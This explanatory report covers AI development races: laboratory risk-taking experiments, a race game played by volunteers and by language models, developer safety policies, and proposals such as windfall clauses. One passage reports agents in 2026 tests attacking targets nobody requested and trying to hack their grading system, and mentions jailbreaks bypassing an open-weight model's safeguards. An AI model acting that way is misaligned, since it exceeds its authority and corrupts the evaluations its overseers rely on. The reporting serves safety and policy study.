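The bigger difference is who is harmed when a gamble fails. A weightlifter who fails a lift keeps the best of any earlier successful lifts. *Risk taking in competition* (Ozbeklik and Smith, 2017) studied 579 professional golf matches in the match-play format, where a terrible shot can lose a player at most one hole. Fund managers risk other people's savings, but those people chose to invest and can usually withdraw their money, unlike the outsiders an AI catastrophe would harm.

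Racing drivers endanger others, but a driver who causes a crash is usually in it, so drivers have a strong reason to be careful. They have also seen enough crashes to know roughly which moves are dangerous. An AI developer would suffer in a catastrophe too, but it can't learn the odds from previous ones, and skipping a test puts nobody at the company in immediate physical danger. NASCAR officials can wave a black flag to remove a reckless driver from the race. Developers without these restraints could take more risk than drivers, even if they respond to prizes in the same way.

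## What do experiments show, including games that imitate an AI race?

In an experiment, researchers can set the prizes and compare people who face different rules, which is rarely possible with racing drivers or fund managers. The simplest experiments are laboratory tournaments, where volunteers choose how much risk to take, and sometimes how hard to work, for small cash prizes. More recent experiments imitate an AI race.

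### Do people gamble when the theory says they should?

Hvide predicted that two rivals would both choose a wide spread so that neither had to work hard. Nieken (2010), in *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments*, tested this with pairs of volunteers. Each volunteer chose between a narrow and a wide distribution of luck, and both then saw how much luck would matter before they chose their effort. They worked less when luck mattered more, as the theory predicts, but they didn't learn to choose the wide distribution. About half were still not choosing it after 27 rounds, according to Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*

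The volunteers also seemed to base their effort on their own choice of risk and to ignore their rival's. This weakens the case for gambling, because choosing a wide distribution can't make a rival ease off if the rival ignores that choice. Those who stuck with the narrow distribution may therefore have lost little by it.

People seem to follow the theory better when a gamble directly affects their chance of winning. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had pairs of volunteers choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. The best choice depends on the size of any lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed together. Suppose the leader is one point ahead and a gamble either gains or loses three points. If both players gamble and one coin flip decides both outcomes, the leader is certain to stay ahead. The volunteers mostly behaved as the model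 predicted.

In *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found that volunteers took more risk when a smaller share of contestants won. The theory assumes that contestants work out what their rivals will do, but the volunteers relied on simple rules of thumb instead.

### Effort and spread under four prize schemes

Andersson and colleagues let 237 volunteers in Copenhagen pay for both more effort and a wider spread of possible results. The researchers explained the choice using an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward makes every shot land further away, while lengthening its barrel makes both very long and very short shots more likely.

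The volunteers competed in groups of three. Each result was equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 points of the contestant's effort, and a contestant could pay to widen that range by up to 30 points in each direction. x points of effort or spread cost x²/20, so 10 points cost 5 and 30 points cost 45. Every group played under four prize schemes, each with prizes totaling 360 Danish crowns, or about $61.

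| Prizes for first, second and third | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted added spread | Actual added spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

A wider spread makes first and last place more likely and second place less likely. In theory, it is therefore worth buying only when the gap between the first and second prizes is larger than the gap between the second and third. Of these four schemes, only winner-take-all meets that condition. Contestants did add the most spread under winner-take-all, and the differences from the other three schemes are statistically significant but small. Including the 50 points of spread that everyone started with, results could differ from a contestant's effort by up to 55.5 points under winner-take-all, compared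 with 53.8 when the top two shared the prize.

Some of the spread that contestants bought under the other schemes was probably a mistake. They bought less as they gained experience. Those who did better on a test of careful reasoning also bought less, except under winner-take-all, where some spread is worthwhile in theory. The contestants who worked hardest tended to add the most spread, so an organiser who excluded the biggest gamblers might lose some of the most productive people.

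### Copying winners and caring about rank

Competition can also lead people to take risks that don't improve their prospects. In a tournament that Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) studied, the best strategy was to take no risk. Fewer than 10 percent of volunteers followed it in the first rounds of the most competitive version, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Volunteers took less risk when they had fewer rivals, and Gürtler and colleagues found the same pattern in biathlon.

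Volunteers in Eriksen and Kvaløy's experiment also took less risk when they could not see the last winner's choice. When they could see it, it strongly influenced what the others did next. Copying a winner can be misleading, because the winner of a risky contest is often someone who gambled and got lucky.

Rank can affect people's choices even when it earns them nothing. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) gave 204 finance professionals €90 each to invest over eight rounds. They divided the money between a safe asset and a risky one, and could borrow to invest up to twice what they had. Their pay depended only on their own final wealth, and one fifth of them, chosen at random, received it.

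The professionals who saw an anonymous league table of their group of six after each round took more risk than those who saw no table, and the people near the bottom took the most. A third set competed for money as well as rank, with nothing for anyone who finished below average, but they took no more risk than those who saw only the table. When Kirchler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 432 students, the league table made no difference.

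Experiments with students may therefore understate how strongly people in a competitive industry react to falling behind. If AI developers resemble the finance professionals, some might race for prestige even if they shared the money equally.

### A game that imitates an AI race

The game in the first section, in which volunteers chose safe or unsafe moves, comes from an evolutionary model of an AI race that Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published in 2020. In Fernández Domingos and Han's version, two players split a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, which is 1 for a safe move and 1.5 for an unsafe one. A safe move also costs 1. Two safe players therefore earn 1 each, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

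The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever has advanced furthest wins 100, or both players get 50 if they tie. A winner can then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were unsafe. For example, if the maximum risk is 60 percent and a third of the winner's moves were unsafe, the chance is 20 percent.

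The table shows a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If these were the only plans, a player would do best to be unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent and to copy the rival when it is 60 or 90 percent. But players can also switch between safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who makes just one unsafe move has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 on average instead of 59.

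Evolutionary models do not assume that players work out the best plan. Players sometimes compare their earnings with someone else's, and switch to that person's plan with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β·d)),

where d is how much more the other person earns and β measures how strongly players respond to the difference. Occasionally a player tries a plan at random. Fernández Domingos and Han allow four plans: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after either a safe or an unsafe start.

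When players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts that unsafe moves will drop suddenly as the maximum risk rises. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated that with β, the strength of this response, set to 2, players would make unsafe moves 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent.

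### How volunteers played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants played in pairs and could see both players' moves, earnings, accumulated risk and positions. The prize was worth £2.

| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe moves after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
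| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting it. They expected that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles they preferred, would predict their unsafe moves.

The evolutionary model also did poorly at its original setting, since the sharp drop it predicted between 60 and 90 percent did not appear. It fits better with β at 0.01, but its players then hardly respond to earnings. A player who saw another plan earning 10 more would switch to it 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The better fit is therefore weak evidence that the model explains what people did.

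People in the group with a maximum risk of only 10 percent made more unsafe moves. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first volunteers behaved, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group whose maximum risk was 60 percent and 43 percent of the group whose maximum risk was 90 percent. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

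### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. At that ratio, someone who made an unsafe move half the time after a rival's safe move would make one about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe move.

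The estimated size of this effect depends on the method. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds increase by about 80 percent in the fullest version of the main regression. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a different type of regression in advance, one that allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others. With that type, the increase is about 33 percent and narrowly misses statistical significance.

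The evidence about falling behind is weaker, even though falling behind is the subject of the paper's title. The next table shows how the odds of an unsafe move change with each step a player is ahead, according to the fullest regression.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
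| Both unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were less careful by a statistically significant margin only when both players had just made safe moves. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant in a version that left out the player's first move. After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead were more likely to make another.

The regression may understate the effect of falling behind. People who favour unsafe moves tend to get ahead and then keep making them, so leaders can look reckless even if being ahead makes a person more careful. The experiment can't separate the effect of a player's position from that of their taste for risk, because players' own choices determined who was ahead. A better test would give some players a head start at random.

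### What happens when experimenters vary the competition?

Everyone in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe moves also paid more in every round, which could tempt someone playing alone. Measuring the effect of the race would require a comparison group that made the same choices without a rival, or with a smaller prize gap.

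The setback also differs from an AI catastrophe because it never affects the loser. When the maximum risk is high, a player can avoid the danger by staying half a step behind an unsafe rival. In a real AI race, staying behind would not protect a developer if the leader caused a catastrophe. Because players' choices in the game don't endanger others, it can't show whether people would be more or less careful if they did.

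*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) compared volunteers who had competitive pay with volunteers who did not. They could gather evidence to make a task less risky, much as a developer might test a system before releasing it. Volunteers with competitive pay sometimes gathered more evidence than the others when they knew nothing about their peers, but they gathered less when they could see what their peers were doing or how well their peers were doing.

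AI companies can see one another's products, so the second case is probably closer to their situation. That case also fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that countries in a close race cut safety more when they can see each other's progress. Although the task did not imitate AI development, this experiment provides better evidence that competition can discourage testing than the AI race game does.

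### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. The table compares the models' first five rounds with those of the human volunteers.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

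GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into 11 common patterns. The human records covered all 11, while the Claude Opus 5 records covered only two.

The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. GPT-5-nano made 12 to 15 percent of its moves unsafe whatever the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at 10 percent and almost never at 90. Two identical players who must stick to one kind of move also earn the most by playing unsafe at 10 percent and safe at 90, though unsafe play earns only slightly more at 10 percent.

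The rival's last move best predicted whether people would make an unsafe move, and the same held for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's share of unsafe moves rose steadily as rivals were added. The payoffs in each round changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of extra competition.

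Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how much the executive running their company liked risk, on a six-level scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model that plays safely under neutral instructions may therefore play much less safely for a company that asks it to be bold.

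It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the race and 17 percent about expected earnings. When they put the same rules into different stories, its share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. A model can make plausible moves without understanding how they affect the race, but the test doesn't show whether this was true of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

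These results are weak evidence of how AI companies behave now, since their decisions involve executives, investors and regulators, and real money is at stake. They would become more relevant if companies let AI models decide how much testing to do. Two companies that used different models might then react very differently to the same move by a rival.

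## Is frontier AI a winner-take-all race, and have developers cut safety to stay ahead?

The volunteers in the AI race game knew how much they would earn by finishing first, but AI companies have to guess. So far, several companies have earned large sums at the same time, and rivals have matched new models within months. Some people in the industry still think one developer could gain a permanent lead. A company that believes this has a reason to cut safety work, even if it is wrong.

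### How quickly do rivals catch up?

A lead is worth less if rivals can soon offer something equally good. One measure of how soon they can is the lag between proprietary models, which customers can use only through services the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

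The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had matched the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. The table adds older estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

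| Date | Ability | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | Raschka | 3 months |

These estimates rely on different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The estimates don't suggest that the leaders' advantage is growing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025.

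Other proprietary developers are even closer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while Google's best model tied with Claude Fable 5.1. In Gan's baseline, a lab three months ahead of two tied rivals would win 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three were tied.

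All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier privately, so the real lead could be longer.

### Who earns the money?

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives recent figures for the two largest companies that specialise in AI models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
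| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion (funding round) | $1.4 trillion (target for its stock market listing) |

The revenue figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead because the companies count sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. An attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $70 billion instead of $50 billion. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion would reduce Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue from 63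 percent to about 55 percent.

The lead has also changed hands. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, which was initially much larger. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since regained momentum with new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents.

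Customers can often switch developers easily. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes trying Moonshot's model on the day it became available, using a command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. The model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. A company that has built a complicated product around one model would probably find switching harder.

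When customers can easily switch between models, a permanent monopoly is less likely, but each release can matter more. If most customers move to whichever model is best this month, a developer that finishes its tests a month late may lose a month of those customers' business. The industry may therefore resemble a series of races for a temporary lead more than a single winner-take-all race.

### Could one developer still win everything?

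Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer with more customers can afford to spend more on the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. That is almost 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Costs on this scale keep small companies out, but they can leave room for more than one large company. Building large airliners is also extremely expensive, and Airbus and Boeing share most of that market.

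High valuations show that investors expect enormous profits from AI, but they don't show how developers will divide those profits. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, investors may expect it to share a large market with several rivals, or they may think it has an even chance of winning a market worth $2.5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Both possibilities give the same valuation, but the second would tempt a developer to take much greater risks.

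The strongest argument for a winner-take-all prize is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

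Suppose two labs follow the same path and one is three months behind the other. If AI's capabilities double every six months by some measure, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the laggard's. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead would make the leader's AI eight times as capable. A short lead can therefore become a large advantage. But the laggard would still reach each level three months later, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it, for example by taking most of the customers and chips.

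Copying could help laggards keep up, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming points out that Moonshot improved its Kimi model even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This suggests that laggards can make progress without copying, though it doesn't show how much of Moonshot's progress came from its own research.

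Developers' behaviour depends more on the prize they expect than on the actual prize. In the first section's example, skipping tests raises a developer's expected payoff if the loser gets nothing, but not if the two developers split the prize evenly. A developer that wrongly expected a winner-take-all prize would therefore risk catastrophe and lower its own expected payoff. It might not discover the mistake until the race was over.

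Some evidence suggests that developers expect a decisive prize. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, so this may overstate what Anthropic's leaders believe. People can also rush without a decisive prize. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study rushed even though losing a race reduced their citations by only about a fifth.

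### What do developers' safety rules say about rivals?

The three leading developers' safety policies all take rivals' actions into account. In April 2025, OpenAI amended its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly said that its use of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

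Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, and the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix remains in *Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Fortune (2026) reports that the February change commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts but leaves the company much less constrained by its own rules than before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued.

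Other parts of the policy have become stricter. Anthropic (2026) said the February version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The April revision also lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its directors.

Kaplan's argument depends on how much danger one developer can remove by being careful alone. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab that is careful against a fast rival lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points if only the winner's project is dangerous, but by 7.2 points if each lab's project can cause a catastrophe on its own. The argument is therefore strongest when a rival's model already lets people cause the same harm, and weaker when each model could separately escape its developer's control.

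A promise to match rivals' safety cuts can encourage caution, because a company that cuts safety work knows that its advantage may not last. But one careless developer can also give all the others a reason to lower their standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because a second rival could respond to OpenAI's new standard by lowering its own.

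### Have developers shortened their tests?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, whereas earlier testers had several months. OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because shorter tests make a release more dangerous only if they miss more problems, and we can't tell whether they do from the number of days.

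In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into outside computer systems during tests. In the incident that most concerned Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system grading them. He wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also warned that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could worsen AI's risks. His main concern about the incident was what more capable agents with the same faults could do. That concern is a reason to slow down, but it isn't evidence that competition caused the incident.

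Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which proposed ways to pace AI development. But she also lists two model releases from OpenAI and one from Anthropic in September, followed by one from Google in October, and remarks that the three companies had been calling for brakes on AI at the same time.

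The models predict this for companies that would prefer everyone to slow down but don't want to do so alone. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus indicates that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards the rules he wanted for the whole industry.

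### When developers hold back

Developers have also restricted models they could have sold more widely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic offered it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

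About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Uren (2026) had argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. But even a temporary restriction can help if defenders repair their software before attackers get a comparable model.

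The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up sales for safety, but not that it will slow its research, because it can restrict one model while training the next. Restricting a model also costs less when the developer expects to sell a safer version later.

Anthropic has delayed research at least once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed training a new model while it improved its safeguards against theft. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month late reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. The delay may therefore have been a substantial sacrifice, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason for it, since a thief could have given the model to a rival. A delay to prevent harm only to outsiders would be better evidence of restraint.

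Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to sacrifice profit for safety, but leaves them to decide how much. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

### Do customers and recruits reward safety?

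Amodei argues that competition can also make developers more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that develops good safety methods can publish them for others to adopt. Responsible practices also attract talented recruits. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

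If he is right, some safety work improves a developer's chance of winning, and the models' trade-off between safety and speed would not apply to that work. Anthropic's commercial success is consistent with this argument, since the company overtook OpenAI while promoting itself as careful.

Recruits and customers can reward only the safety work they know about. They can read a published safety policy but may never learn that a company skipped a week of internal tests. Customers also have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect their own data than for ones that protect strangers. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to better models, lower prices and agents. Customers may care about safety and still choose a product for reasons like these.

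Amodei also acknowledges that a careful company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead to serve its mission. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and argues that the rules Amodei supports would favour Anthropic.

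### Could something other than the prize explain this behaviour?

A developer might test too little or release models too quickly for reasons unrelated to a winner-take-all prize. The explanations make different predictions about what the developer would do if its domestic commercial rivals disappeared.

| Reason for moving fast | What the company would do without those rivals |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing the prize to them | Slow down and test more |
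| Belief that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Carry on much as before |
| Fear that another country will be first | Carry on until foreign developers fell behind |
| Wish to get the benefits or revenue sooner | Carry on much as before |

Anthropic doesn't seem optimistic about AI in general. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, so he may be more optimistic about his own company's models than about AI as a whole. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to be first.

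Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would then bear much of the losses, which is the hazard externality in the models. This could make a developer less careful even if it had no rivals.

National rivalry is also hard to separate from competition between companies. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A company with no American competitors could hold the same view, and it would find little reassurance in Moonshot being three months behind. Sharing profits among American companies wouldn't remove this reason to hurry.

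Developers have some reasons to hurry that don't depend on competition. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes this will see every month of delay as harmful. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power also needs revenue soon.

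Kaplan's statement is the most direct evidence that competition affects decisions about safety, because he cited competitors as the reason for not stopping unilaterally. But executives may find it easier to blame rivals than to admit that they want the revenue.

Many experts consider competition dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations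 and governments carried on as usual. The estimate fell below 10 percent with practical safety measures in place.

These figures record what the experts believed and don't measure how often races cause disasters. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics covered races between states as well as companies, so the answers can't separate commercial prizes from national rivalry.

Hill and Stein compared racing scientists with publicly funded groups that had less reason to race, but AI has no similar comparison group because every leading developer has rivals. Researchers could instead check whether a company's safety tests become shorter or find fewer faults when a competitor is about to release a model. They could do this if developers published when each test began and ended, what it covered and which problems emerged only after release.

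## Which changes to prizes and penalties reduce risk-taking?

Sharing the prize reduces what developers gain by winning, and making them pay for harm increases what they lose in a catastrophe. The earlier example of two labs illustrates roughly how much each change could reduce risk-taking.

### Splitting the prize

In that example, a fast project beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. The winning project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is fast and a 2 percent chance if it is careful. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each lab loses a further L. Suppose the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and nothing. The table shows one lab's expected prize.

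| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 49 | 35.3 |
| **Lab is fast** | 56.3 | 45 |

Against a careful rival, going fast now raises the expected prize by 7.3 instead of 23. It still adds 6.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so the lab gains from going fast only if L is below about 114, down from 359. Against a fast rival, the limit falls from about 1,588 to 605.

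When L is between 114 and 605, each lab does best by copying the other, so sharing the prize doesn't guarantee that they will be careful, but it lowers the trust they need in each other. If L is 500 and the prize is shared, a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 6 percent likely to be careful, compared with 66 percent in the winner-take-all race.

If the loser received at least 48.5, being careful would always be the better choice, even if L were zero. But a lab that earns almost as much by losing has little reason to work hard. Doraszelski's example of firms that could copy an invention for free had the same problem.

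### The windfall clause

Competing companies have no organiser to divide the prize for them, so they would have to commit to sharing it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The effect depends on τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and on d, which measures how firms feel about the donation. If d is 0, they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves, and if d is 1, they consider it as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces enmity, e, to

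e·(1 − τ) / (1 − τ·d).

Enmity falls because the winner and the losers value the donated money equally, so who wins matters less to them. If d is 1, the clause doesn't affect safety, because it reduces the value of winning and the value lost when a disaster destroys the prize by the same proportion.

The next table shows the model's results for two firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ at 2, e at 0.5 and d at 0.3. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

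| Share of the prize pledged | Disaster probability | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms gain by promising to give everything away, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money. They would sign the full pledge as long as d was below 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with μ and e both at 1, they would sign if d was below 0.83, because without the pledge a disaster would probably leave them with nothing.

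However, a firm benefits from its rivals' pledges even if it doesn't make one. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs.

Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas support this for the more dangerous race but not for the milder one. A firm with a large lead will take most or all precautions anyway, so the clause mainly costs it money. When d is 0.3, the leader would be better off without the full pledge 68 percent of the time in the milder race and 9 percent of the time in the dangerous one. Negotiating a smaller pledge might persuade some of these leaders to stay.

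A firm is most tempted to break its promise after it has won safely, because donating the money can no longer make the race safer. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A less powerful winner could still avoid paying by moving profits to another company or spending them on chips before they counted as a windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to find the pledge cheap because a windfall seemed unlikely. That argument is weaker now that investors value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

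### Promising to help a rival

A company could also promise to leave the race if a rival is about to win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

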